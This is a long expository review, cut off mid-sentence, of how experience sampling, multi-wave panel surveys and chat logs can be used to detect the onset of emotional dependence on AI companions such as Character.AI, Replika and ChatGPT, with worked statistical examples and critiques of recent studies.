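# Experience sampling methods for studying emotional dependence on AI companions

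## What experience sampling measures and what counts as dependence

In experience sampling, people answer short questions many times over days or weeks, each time about what they are feeling or doing at that moment or shortly before. A phone alert prompts the participant to answer a few questions, and after two weeks the researcher has dozens of short reports from her rather than a single long one. Psychologists have used the method for nearly half a century, mostly to study mood, symptoms and everyday activities.

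A few researchers have now used experience sampling to study AI companions, meaning conversational AI that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies sell products for this purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, but many people use general assistants like ChatGPT in the same way. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that companion apps alone had reached 220 million downloads by July 2025. The worry is that some users come to depend on the AI to stay emotionally steady themselves, and that nobody notices until the dependence is well established. Researchers have three main tools for detecting it early: retrospective surveys, in which people summarise past weeks or months from memory; usage logs, which record when and how long someone chats; and experience sampling. No published study appears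 to have used all three on the same users and checked them against an agreed criterion of dependence, so any comparison has to rely on partial evidence.

Experience sampling took shape at the University of Chicago in the 1970s, where Suzanne Prescott worked on it as a doctoral student with the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi. In 1977 they and Reed Larson published an early study of teenagers, who carried pagers and filled in a short form when the pager went off. Medical researchers separately developed much the same procedure. They wanted patients to record pain or craving where it happened, because patients recall such things badly in the clinic, and in the 1990s they named it ecological momentary assessment (EMA). The two terms now refer to largely the same practice.

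Studies differ in what prompts a report. In signal-contingent sampling, participants report at times the researcher picks. Random times keep participants from preparing for the prompt, but evenly spaced times suit some statistical models better. In event-contingent sampling, participants report whenever a particular event happens, such as the end of a chat session. In end-of-day designs, participants complete one diary entry each evening, which is less disruptive and requires them to remember only that day's events.

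The choice of prompt schedule affects which signs of dependence on AI a study captures. Event-contingent prompts can cover every session, but they miss distress at separation, which occurs outside sessions. A user who lies awake during a server outage, for example, receives no prompt. A random signal earlier that evening might have reached her, though random signals also miss many ten-minute chats. An evening diary captures some of both in less detail, and it suits questions about the whole day, such as whether she kept a resolution to stay off the app.

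### Averages and departures

The reason to put up with all this buzzing is a simple piece of arithmetic. Write $y_{it}$ for the report that person $i$ gives at time $t$. Then

$$y_{it} = \mu_i + d_{it}$$

where $\mu_i$ is that person's own average and $d_{it}$ is the departure from it at that moment. Differences in $\mu_i$ are differences between people. Movement in $d_{it}$ is within-person change, and onset is a matter of within-person change: the first sustained rise in someone's dependence above their own earlier level.

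Two hypothetical users rate each evening, from 0 to 10, how much they needed the AI that day to feel all right, and a researcher averages the ratings by week.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 | Own mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 90 minutes a day | 6.1 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Ben, 20 minutes a day | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

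Ana is the heavier user and is more dependent than Ben in every week, but her departures never exceed 0.2, while Ben's range from −1.0 to +2.0. A questionnaire in week 6 with a cut-off at 5 would flag Ana but not Ben. A log of minutes would do the same if Ben's use stayed at twenty minutes while the content changed from recipes to late-night confession.

A single survey yields one value of $y_{it}$ per person, which cannot be split into an average and a departure from it. With two surveys, subtracting one value from the other removes the average, $\mu_i$. The difference would show that Ben's score had risen but not when, and an unusually bad day on the day of either survey could create or hide it. If the questions cover "the past six months", errors of memory also affect the answers.

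Experience sampling has two limits in detecting the onset of dependence. The first is that a person's average can hide a rise. Ben's mean of 2.0 includes the weeks of his rise, so week 4, at 1.9, looks slightly below average for him, though it is well above the 1.1 mean of his first three weeks. Detecting onset therefore requires a baseline from before the rise and a rule for how large and how lasting a rise must be, and researchers have not agreed on such a rule. The second limit is that onset may come before the study begins, as it may have for Ana a year earlier. She may well be the one who needs help, but six weeks of perfect data would show only a flat line.

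A pattern across people may not hold within one person over time. Heavy users might be lonelier on average than light users, even though each heavy user feels less lonely on days when they chat more.

### Dependence, use, attachment and addiction

Emotional dependence on an AI means needing it for emotional stability and feeling distress when it is unavailable. In severe forms, the person also loses control over their use or suffers harm in other parts of life. The idea comes from research on human relationships. The systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (2026) says the term there describes excessive reliance on someone for affection, sometimes with compulsive behaviour and the loss of other sources of support. It also says that existing evidence does not establish the same pattern with AI as a clinical disorder.

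Frequent use is distinct from dependence, and a survey of older adults in China shows how far the two can differ. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou between March and May 2026. Of these, 168 had used conversational AI in the previous three months for company or reassurance, or to share their day or their feelings. Among people with an average level of human contact, these users scored about 1.2 points lower than non-users on a loneliness scale running from 3 to 9, after adjustment for age, health, income and other circumstances. The gap was 1.6 points at the lower quartile of human contact and 0.7 at the upper.

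Among the 168 users, however, greater dependence was associated with more loneliness. The researchers averaged four items into a dependence index from 1 to 5. Each additional point was associated with 0.75 more points of loneliness (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 1.01), with frequency of use and human contact held constant. Frequency showed no clear association with loneliness (−0.22 points per category, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to 0.08). Because the researchers recorded frequency in only three coarse categories, this is weak evidence that frequency doesn't matter, but better evidence that counting days of use cannot replace a measure of dependence.

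The two findings are compatible because one compares users with non-users and the other compares users with each other. Users can be less lonely than non-users on average even if the most dependent users are lonelier than the rest. But both findings compare different people on one occasion, so the survey cannot show whether loneliness leads to dependence, dependence leads to loneliness, or some earlier distress produces both. The survey also used a convenience sample, drawn from six health centres and their neighbourhoods.

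Attachment is a bond, which can be strong without being a problem. To measure it, Chen and colleagues at Beijing Normal University interviewed 52 users with emotional ties to an AI, then surveyed 673 Chinese users. They produced a 20-item inventory with four parts: the sense that the connection is genuine, separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy. Only separation anxiety is clearly a form of dependence. Scores correlated more strongly with the share of a person's chats that was emotional (0.44) than with daily time spent (0.27). They also correlated with a greater sense of flourishing through the AI (0.53), which is some reason not to read a high score as a symptom. However, the flourishing questions all referred to the AI, so anyone fond of their chatbot would tend to score high on both.

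The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026) distinguishes the strength of the bond from dependence on AI in general, and both from "dysregulation", a lasting difficulty in adapting when one particular AI relationship changes or ends. It offers this as a hypothesis to test and does not claim to have found a syndrome.

Addiction is the most loaded of the terms related to dependence. Psychologists who study gambling and gaming commonly look for six components: preoccupation, use to change one's mood, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse. According to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), researchers who checked users' posts against six such components found people who could not stop thinking about the chatbot, felt anxious when they tried to quit, and saw their work, studies or relationships suffer. One user described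 chest pain when not chatting. The posts fell into three patterns: role play and fantasy worlds, emotional attachment, and endless question-and-answer loops. People in the last group may have a real problem without being emotionally dependent.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) traces most measures of "AI dependence" to scales for social media, smartphone or internet addiction, or to items that researchers wrote themselves. The review warns that items about craving and withdrawal may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence, the need for a tool to get things done. It also notes that other scales measure strong attachment but not any sign of dependence.

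In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots weekly whether they felt dependent on them. Seventy-four agreed, but their overall scores fell on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale. Their median response to a statement that they were emotionally dependent on AI chatbots was 1 out of 5, the same as for the other participants. Their median for feeling uneasy or upset without access was 2 out of 4, compared with 1 for the others.

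Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales do not match how young adults experience dependence, and they argue for new ones built on users' own accounts of constant use, saving effort and handing over thinking. It seems at least as likely that scores were low because the scales measure emotional dependence and the participants' dependence was mostly functional. Only five of the 74 reported using chatbots for companionship-related reasons, and much of what the group described was homework, coding and decisions. Some participants were exceptions, such as one who felt a need to talk to a chatbot to get over strong anxiety, but the median does not show such cases. The question "do you feel dependent?" is also a poor criterion for emotional dependence, because most people who say yes may mean something else by it.

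The 74 used chatbots several times a day and the others several times a week, and the 74 more often said that their use had increased a lot. Session length did not distinguish the groups. For designing prompts, how often a person turns to the AI, and how that changes, may therefore be more informative than session length.

### Which questions fit a single moment

Dependence scales were not written for repeated phone prompts. Some of their items describe a state that a person is either in or not in at a given moment, while others describe a history. The time windows in the table are based on the wording of the items, not on test results.

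| What the item covers | Survey | Shortest sensible window |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling unsettled because the AI is unavailable | Chen and colleagues, Guangzhou | Right now |
| Turning to the AI to calm down | Chen and colleagues, Guangzhou | Since the last prompt |
| Difficulty stopping a conversation | Chen and colleagues, Guangzhou | Just after a session |
| Becoming fully absorbed while chatting | Milton and colleagues | Just after a session |
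| Opening the chatbot without having meant to | Milton and colleagues | Today |
| Losing sleep over it | Milton and colleagues | Last night |
| Trying to cut down and failing | Milton and colleagues | Weeks |
| Losing interest in other activities, damaged relationships | Milton and colleagues | Months |

Momentary questions work well for measuring distress, urge and loss of control within a session, but not for measuring the harm that marks severe dependence, which a study using prompts alone would miss. Experience sampling is therefore better at observing the early components of dependence than the full condition, which arguably makes it well suited to detecting onset.

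Repeated reports can also replace a question that people find hard to answer. One Guangzhou item concerns relying on AI to calm down when upset. To respond, a person has to review her own habits and estimate how being upset and chatting go together. A researcher can estimate that link directly by asking at each prompt how upset she is and whether she has chatted since the previous one, and then fitting, for each person,

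$$u_{i,t+1} = a_i + b_i s_{it} + e_{i,t+1}$$

Here $s_{it}$ is how upset person $i$ is at prompt $t$, $u_{i,t+1}$ is her use of the AI between that prompt and the next, $a_i$ is her level of use when she is not upset, and $e_{i,t+1}$ is the part of her use that the model does not explain. The slope $b_i$ measures how much her use rises as she becomes more upset. If it grows from one month to the next, she is turning to the AI more readily when she is upset, even if her total use stays flat. Estimating the slope requires many prompts, including a fair number when she is upset, so data from two weeks in which she was content would be almost useless. A steep slope does not prove dependence, because people also call friends when they are upset.

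### The dispute over the construct

Some psychologists doubt that there is a disorder to detect. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, questioned the idea of "ChatGPT addiction", and others cite their paper when warning against treating ordinary use as illness. A critical narrative review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* has since gone further. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that the reviewers examined 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. They accept that these bonds can be personally meaningful and that people's involvement varies widely, but judge that the studies do not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

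That conclusion concerns the evidence in 12 studies and leaves open whether some users are in trouble. Researchers on the other side can point to people who plainly suffer. When Replika removed its erotic role-play function, users on a Reddit forum responded with grief, anger and distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026) likens these reactions to withdrawal, while granting that they may not amount to a diagnosable condition. But people also grieve when they lose something they love, and a single report of distress can't distinguish grief from withdrawal. It would help to know how the distress changes over the following weeks and whether it keeps someone from work or friends.

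The scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026) notes that no official diagnosis defines dependence on AI, although some researchers have borrowed criteria from the American psychiatric manual, the DSM-5. The evidence is also limited. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) graded the strength of the evidence in 22 empirical records on conversational AI, rating 16 as lower and six as moderate. Yan also stresses that reliance, attachment, problematic use and dependence refer to different processes.

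Researchers can postpone deciding whether to call dependence an "addiction", but to detect its onset they need a criterion for which users have become dependent and when. Until they agree on one, they cannot count how often any method detects an onset, misses one or raises a false alarm.

### The proposal to sample relationships with AI

Ventura and Köbis (2024) made an early case for using experience sampling on these relationships. Their position paper, *Understanding Opportunities and Risks of Synthetic Relationships*, was presented at a workshop in Thessaloniki in December 2024. They define synthetic relationships as continuing associations in which an AI tool influences a person's thoughts, feelings or actions, and they objected that most research covered only one-time interactions. Participants in such studies can easily tell that the AI is the focus, so they may behave as they think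 the experimenter wants, and the studies are too short to show effects that take months to build up. Studies of existing customers have selection bias, and researchers can't see or control what a commercial product is doing.

They argued that experience sampling would let researchers follow small shifts in trust, engagement and dependency during daily life. They wanted to combine it with behavioural data on how often and how long people interact, and whether they are disclosing feelings or completing tasks, because people may not notice their own growing reliance. Logs can show this increase while prompts capture how it feels, and disagreement between the two is also informative.

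Ventura and Köbis also credit experience sampling with detecting changes that people do not consciously acknowledge. Comparing a person's answers with their own average can do this up to a point, even though the answers are self-reported. Ben only has to report how today went, and the data can show that his answers have been climbing for three weeks even if he hasn't noticed. But if he doesn't recognise today's need as a need, more prompts won't reveal it, so the log is useful in such cases.

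The third part of their plan is a chatbot that the researchers build themselves. Commercial systems and their users adapt to each other, so it is hard to tell which is causing a change in the other. With their own system, researchers could adjust the AI's behaviour on a randomised schedule, earlier for some groups and later for others, and compare the results. The drawback is that participants may not grow dependent on an assigned companion in the way they do on one they sought out at a bad time in their lives. The paper contains no data, and it leaves open how often to prompt people, for how many weeks, and what size of shift should count as the start of dependence.

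## A twelve-month survey of chatbot companionship and loneliness

Ventura and Köbis complained that most studies are too short to show effects that take months to build up. The simplest remedy is to ask the same people the same questions several times over a year. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, did this with more than 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia.

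Folk and Dunn ran four surveys, or waves, four months apart. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people completed at least one wave, 466 completed three and 979 completed all four. In each wave, participants reported how often they had used chatbots in the past four months for social purposes, such as advice on life decisions, regular social conversation or companionship. They also rated how emotionally isolated they had felt over the same period, on a single item, and completed a broader measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn also recorded breakups, relocations, new relationships and new parenthood, because these could change both loneliness and chatbot use.

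In each wave, 26% to 30% of participants reported some social use of chatbots. The average frequency hardly changed over the year, though some people may have started while others stopped. People who felt more isolated at one wave tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people whose use had increased tended to report more isolation at the wave after that. On the broader scale, low social connection predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict lower connection.

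In 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, Folk described both effects on isolation as small and about equal. Folk warned against calling the result a "spiral", because something else in people's lives could be causing both. The analyses were also exploratory.

The panel measured how often people used chatbots socially and how lonely they were, but not emotional dependence. The Guangzhou survey gave reason to doubt that frequency of use can measure dependence. The panel is more useful for the narrower question of whether people turn to chatbots more after they have become lonelier. That relationship resembles the slope $b_i$ in the previous section, but it is measured over months and averaged over everyone.

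### How a cross-lagged model works

Researchers usually analyse a panel of this kind with a cross-lagged panel model. Write $\ell_{it}$ for the loneliness of person $i$ at wave $t$ and $x_{it}$ for that person's social use of chatbots. Leaving out constants, the model is a pair of equations:

$$\ell_{it} = \phi_\ell\,\ell_{i,t-1} + \beta\,x_{i,t-1} + e_{it}$$

$$x_{it} = \phi_x\,x_{i,t-1} + \gamma\,\ell_{i,t-1} + v_{it}$$

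The researcher predicts loneliness from loneliness and chatbot use at the previous wave. The coefficient on previous loneliness is $\phi_\ell$. The coefficient on previous use, $\beta$, is the extra loneliness that follows higher use among people who were equally lonely before. The researcher then predicts chatbot use from the same two variables. Here the coefficient on previous loneliness, $\gamma$, is the extra use that follows greater loneliness among people who had used chatbots equally. The residuals $e_{it}$ and $v_{it}$ are allowed to correlate, to account for anything that affects both loneliness and use at the same wave.

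The weakness of $\beta$ is that it compares different people. *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* explains that the classical model mixes stable differences between people with the within-person change that matters for onset. *The Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model as a Statistical Model* (2026) derives the size of the resulting error. Suppose that half the variance in loneliness and half the variance in chatbot use are stable, and that these stable halves correlate at 0.5. Suppose also that people's departures from their own stable levels are unrelated across the two measures, and that departures in loneliness carry over at 0.3 from one wave to the next. The formula then gives $\beta = 0.09$, even though nobody's chatbot use affects their loneliness.

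The random-intercept version of the model deals with this by separating each person's stable level ($\mu_i$) from their departures from it ($d_{it}$), as before, and fitting the two equations only to the departures. Lagged paths often shrink or disappear as a result. *Beyond access*, a study of older adults in China, found that people with persistently narrower digital use had persistently more depressive symptoms, but the within-person path from one wave to the next was −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.10).

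Folk and Dunn claim that increases in a person's chatbot use precede increases in their isolation. Four waves are enough to test this within-person claim by removing each person's stable levels of use and isolation. But this doesn't rule out other causes that change over time. For example, someone whose closest friend moves abroad in March may chat more by May and feel cut off by September, even if the chatbot did not contribute.

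Some experimental evidence supports the idea that chatbot use leads to loneliness. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, found that ChatGPT users assigned to two weeks without AI assistants became less lonely than those assigned to one day without them, though most participants mainly used AI to get work done.

### Why the answer depended on the measure

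Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that emotional isolation is a feeling that shifts, whereas social connection is closer to a stable self-image. A few months of talking to a chatbot might change the feeling without changing how people see their place among others. This is plausible, and it matters for study design because a scale whose scores barely change is poorly suited to detecting onset, even if it is reliable.

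The path from chatbot use to later loneliness may reflect measurement error. A single item is usually noisier than a longer scale, and noise in the loneliness measure can create this path even if use has no effect. The researcher tries to compare people who were equally lonely at the earlier wave, but people with the same score on a noisy item can differ in how lonely they are. Among them, the heavier chatbot users will tend to be the ones who were lonelier all along.

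Suppose again, under the classical model, that use has no effect, that use and true loneliness correlate at 0.3, and that true loneliness carries over at 0.6. This error then makes $\beta$ about 0.08 if 60% of the variance in the loneliness measure is real, and 0.02 if 90% is. Either Dunn's account or measurement error could therefore explain a small path from use to later loneliness that appears on a single item and fades on a broader scale. The path from loneliness to later use is better supported because it appeared on both measures.

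The non-significant result for social connection is also not proof of no effect, and its path may not differ significantly from the significant one.

### What can vanish between two waves

The interval between survey waves affects the results as much as the choice of scale does. Singh, Verhulst and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using Instrumental Variables to Measure Causation over Time in Cross-Lagged Panel Models* that lagged effects depend on this interval and eventually become undetectable as it lengthens.

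In a hypothetical day-to-day process, one extra unit of chatbot use today adds 0.05 units to tomorrow's loneliness, and 90% of any departure from normal, in either use or loneliness, carries over to the next day. The effect of today's extra use on loneliness after $k$ days is $k \times 0.05 \times 0.9^{k-1}$.

| Gap between measurements | Effect on loneliness |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.05 |
| 10 days | 0.19 |
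| 30 days | 0.07 |
| 60 days | 0.006 |
| 120 days | 0.00002 |

Measuring every ten days would reveal a clear effect that measuring every four months would miss, even with a million participants. Real feelings can change even faster. In a worked example in *Time to Intervene*, most of the lagged effects among self-doubt, fatigue, irritation and restlessness peak when measurements are 30 to 90 minutes apart. The effect of self-doubt on irritation changes sign as the gap lengthens.

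Folk and Dunn's participants summarised four months at a time, so their answers are closer to averages than to snapshots. This helps a little, because a bad fortnight in June can still raise the summer's loneliness score. But if chatting and loneliness both rose during that fortnight, the data don't show which rose first. *Is the Effect of Environmental Attitudes on Behavior Driven Solely by Unobserved Heterogeneity?* discusses the same problem in survey waves a year apart, where an association within one wave may be more sensible to examine if the effect takes days or weeks, although it doesn't show which change came first.

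A real effect across four months would therefore have to come from something slow, such as a lasting habit that gradually crowds out friends. A null result over that interval provides very little evidence about quicker effects.

### Character.AI users one year apart

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users only twice, with a longer gap between waves. Some of the same researchers had earlier surveyed Character.AI users and analysed chats that some of them donated. The new study recruited 1,182 American Character.AI users through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. After an average of 362.5 days, 439 of them (37.1%) returned, and heavier users were less likely to do so. Half of the original sample had already used Character.AI for more than a year, so for many of them any dependence may have begun before the first questionnaire.

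The researchers scored the intensity of chatbot use from daily time, the place of chatbots in a person's routine, and feelings such as being out of touch without them. Higher intensity at baseline predicted higher intensity a year later (a standardised coefficient of 0.43), more use for companionship (0.32) and more self-disclosure (0.28). Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in companionship terms rose from 173 to 217. This is some evidence that people can drift into companionship from other uses, though two measurements are too few to show when the change happened.

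Baseline engagement had no significant direct association with well-being a year later, but higher engagement at follow-up was associated with lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues argue that time with other people explains most of this link, since heavier users spent less time with others in person (−0.17 for intensity), and people who spent more time with others reported higher well-being (about 0.15).

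The coefficients support this argument less strongly than the paper's summary does. Multiplying the coefficients for the two steps gives an indirect effect of about −0.02, while the remaining direct association was −0.06. Less than a third of the estimated link therefore runs through human contact, although the direct association was not statistically significant. The order of events is also uncertain, because the researchers measured in-person contact only at follow-up, in the same questionnaire as the engagement and well-being scores used in the analysis. People who became depressed and stopped seeing friends might have turned to Character.AI afterwards, which would produce the same three correlations.

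To check how much the unmeasured year between the two waves mattered, Zhang and colleagues simulated chatbot use at points during it by blending each person's first and last scores. The link with well-being stayed negative but weakened as the blend moved towards the baseline score. Blending assumes that people moved more or less smoothly from one score to the other, but nobody knows whether they did. A user who became heavily dependent in month four and recovered by month nine would look unchanged. The researchers recommend three or more waves, ecological momentary assessment or continuous logging.

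### Three waves in one semester

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) shortened the gap between survey waves to about eight weeks. The study followed students at four Chinese colleges, with 1,500 valid responses in the first wave and 1,200 students matched across all three. Students answered 20 questions about how supported they had felt by AI chat tools over the past two months and completed scales for loneliness, social anxiety and depression.

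The main result is in the opposite direction from Folk and Dunn's. Students who felt more supported by AI at the second wave were less lonely at the third (−0.166), although the same path from the first wave to the second was weak and not significant (−0.043). Feeling supported by AI also predicted more social anxiety at the next wave (about 0.16 both times), which predicted more loneliness. The association with lower loneliness held for students with plenty of support from family and friends but not for those with little.

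These findings need not contradict the twelve-month panel, because feeling supported by an AI is different from using one often. Still, they are hard to interpret as change within individuals. Hu tried to fit the random-intercept model, but it did not converge, meaning the software could not find a stable set of estimates. This is common when a model estimates many parameters from few waves, and three waves is the minimum for separating a person's usual level from their departures from it. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* reports a similar failure and attributes it to the number of parameters. Hu's published coefficients therefore come from the classical model, which can make stable differences between students look like effects over time.

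Hu recruited whole classes but kept no record of which students were in which class, so the results are probably less statistically significant than reported. The depression figures are also hard to reconcile, because the share of students above the cut-off rose from 55.0% to 72.9% between the second and third waves, while the average score barely moved, from 12.39 to 12.45.

### What people remember of four months

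All of these panels depend on memory, and people tend to remember an experience by its worst or best moment and its end, rather than by its average. How long it lasted matters very little. Psychologists call this the peak-end effect. In a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, which involved more pain but ended less painfully. Similarly, a user asked about four months of isolation may mostly be reporting one terrible weekend and how last week went.

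Current mood may matter as well. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported in 1983 that people who were telephoned on sunny days said they were more satisfied with their lives than people telephoned on rainy days, unless the caller first mentioned the weather. The effect may be smaller than its fame suggests, since Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless found no reliable effect of weather on the answers of more than a million Americans.

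Some recall errors make onset harder to detect than others. If Ben always remembers his months as 20% worse than they were, his rise still shows because the error affects every wave. But if he answers one survey on a miserable evening, the error affects only that wave and can look like a rise.

Derrick Wirtz and colleagues (2003) asked students to report their feelings during spring break and to recall them afterwards. The students remembered both more pleasant and more unpleasant feeling than they had reported at the time. Yet their memory of the holiday predicted whether they wanted to take a similar trip again, and their momentary reports added nothing to the prediction once memory was taken into account. People may decide whether to go back to an AI companion in the same way. If so, a survey that asks how the past months with the chatbot have been could predict continued use better than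 hundreds of momentary ratings, even if it records what happened less accurately.

Surveys also reach more people. If 2% of adults became dependent in a given year (an invented figure), an experience sampling study of 100 people would include about two new cases, while a panel of 2,000 would include about 40. A general panel such as Folk and Dunn's also includes people who do not yet talk to chatbots for company, so researchers can measure their loneliness before they start, which they cannot do in a study that recruits existing companion users.

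## What usage logs and chat transcripts reveal

Unlike a panel survey, a usage log doesn't depend on memory. Some logs record only times and durations, but others include the text of the conversations, which can show a change like Ben's shift from discussing recipes to making confessions. Logs also cover the period before anyone suspected a problem, so they could provide the early baseline needed to detect the onset of dependence.

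### Sorting conversations without reading them

The largest analysis of this kind comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, working with the MIT Media Lab. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) examined more than 3 million conversations from late 2024 onwards. Their project also included a randomised trial, but here they only observed people's normal use of ChatGPT.

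The researchers used a language model to classify conversations so that staff would not read private chats. Each of their 25 classifiers is a written question about a conversation, such as whether ChatGPT has called the user by a pet name, and the model answers yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers first check for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and dependence on ChatGPT for emotional support. If one of these finds such signs, the system runs the related narrower classifiers, which check for behaviour such as seeking support or expressing affection. Most conversations contain little emotion, so this order saves a great deal of computing. The researchers kept only the resulting labels, linked to an internal user number.

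"Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT" examined people who used Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk aloud with ChatGPT. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 on a given day by number of voice messages joined a group of "power users" and stayed in it. The study compared this group with a random sample of other voice users, using automated classifiers to detect signs of emotional use in conversations. Among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, the typical person almost never triggered most of the classifiers, but the top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Emotional use was therefore concentrated in a small minority even among the heaviest users, and a platform-wide average would hide this. The pattern may differ for people who type, because in a separate sample of about 400,000 conversations,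 most classifiers detected their target three to ten times as often in voice chats as in text.

Phang and colleagues also put a short survey on the ChatGPT website and received 4,076 replies. They could compare the answers with the classifier results for around 400 people. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend had a larger share of conversations with emotional signs, including affection and seeking support. This suggests that the classifiers detect something users themselves recognise. The finding is weaker evidence about dependence, since a person can regard ChatGPT as a friend without needing it to stay emotionally steady.

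The part of the analysis closest to a search for onset looked at change over time. For each power user and each classifier, the researchers fitted a straight line,

$$f_{id} = \alpha_i + \lambda_i d + e_{id}$$

where $f_{id}$ is the share of person $i$'s conversations on day $d$ that triggered the classifier, $\alpha_i$ is the starting level, $\lambda_i$ is the daily trend and $e_{id}$ is what the line leaves unexplained. Among people with at least 14 days of use, most trends were flat or falling, but a small group showed a steady rise.

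A straight line is a crude way to find onset, because a rise followed by a recovery could produce a trend of zero, and even a clear upward trend doesn't give a starting date. People also entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use, so some of the falling trends may show them returning to their usual habits, and any rise that led up to that day came before tracking began. Phang and colleagues add that they knew too little about their users to tell whether a rise came from ChatGPT's behaviour or from events in the person's life.

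### Stated purpose and donated chats

Researchers outside the companies usually have to ask users for their chats. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adult users of Character.AI before the one-year follow-up described earlier. Of these, 237 donated chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages in total. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), which reports the study's publication in *Nature Human Behaviour*, gives the number of donors as 244.

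When asked to choose their main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% of participants picked companionship. But 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described their relationship with their favourite chatbot in their own words. Among participants who donated their chat transcripts, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship.

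The three percentages measure different things, so they are not increasingly accurate estimates of the same behaviour. A person who mainly wants entertainment but has one tearful conversation in a hundred is rightly counted among donors with a companionship conversation, and rightly left out of those whose main purpose is companionship. Romantic or intimate role play also appeared in 68.0% of donated sessions, and someone writing a love story with a chatbot may not feel attached to it. The figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports that 47.8% of people who had not chosen companionship as their main purpose had a companionship conversation, which is too low to be compatible with 92.9% of all donors having one. It seems safe to conclude that a single question about purpose misses a good deal of companionship, but these figures don't establish how much.

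Among people with the same intensity of use, all three measures of companionship were associated with lower well-being. Well-being was lower in people who named companionship as their main purpose (a coefficient of −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25), who described their chatbot in those terms (−0.32), or who had a larger share of companionship sessions in their chats (−0.27, 95% confidence interval −0.46 to −0.09). The agreement is reassuring because the chat measure does not rely on people's own account of why they use the service. But the study compares different people at one time, so the association may arise because unhappy people seek more companionship.

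In the survey data, heavier use went with a larger shortfall in well-being among people who named companionship as their main purpose (−0.31 for the interaction). The corresponding chat result was smaller and not statistically significant (−0.13), perhaps because there were far fewer donors. Donors had to install a browser extension and download files, and they chose which chats to share. Zhang and colleagues corrected statistically for who donates, but no correction can recover the chats that people did not share.

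### Rare behaviour and false alarms

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company looked for signs such as exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. At the 400 million weekly users that Phang and colleagues cite for early 2025, 0.15% would be 600,000 people.

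OpenAI's 0.15% estimate is fragile, as the company acknowledges, because detecting rare cases usually means accepting many false positives. If the system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those mistakes would account for two-thirds of the 0.15%. Missed cases would make the estimate too low. OpenAI did not publish either error rate with the figure. It did report that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, not whether users were emotionally attached.

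Surveys produce far larger numbers than chat logs do. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social or emotional interactions with AI, and that a third of them consider their chatbot a friend. Much of the difference must come from definitions, since the survey counted ordinary sociable use.

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) defined 14 behaviours relevant to emotional over-reliance, such as seeking comfort from the AI, letting it judge one's feelings, and claiming that it alone meets one's needs. Five annotators looked for these behaviours in 114 chat transcripts donated by 110 users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding transcripts that consisted only of role play. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of transcripts but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Five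 transcripts contained about 60% of these messages, a concentration similar to what Phang and colleagues found.

The researchers also recorded harm linked to the relationship with the AI, such as distress, loss of autonomy or damage to other relationships. They found it in 12 transcripts, so most people who showed the behaviours showed no visible harm. Part of the link between the behaviours and harm comes from overlapping definitions, because the list of harms includes "dependency" and the 14 behaviours include emotional dependence.

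Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three openly available language models could reproduce the annotators' labels. They scored each detector with the measure

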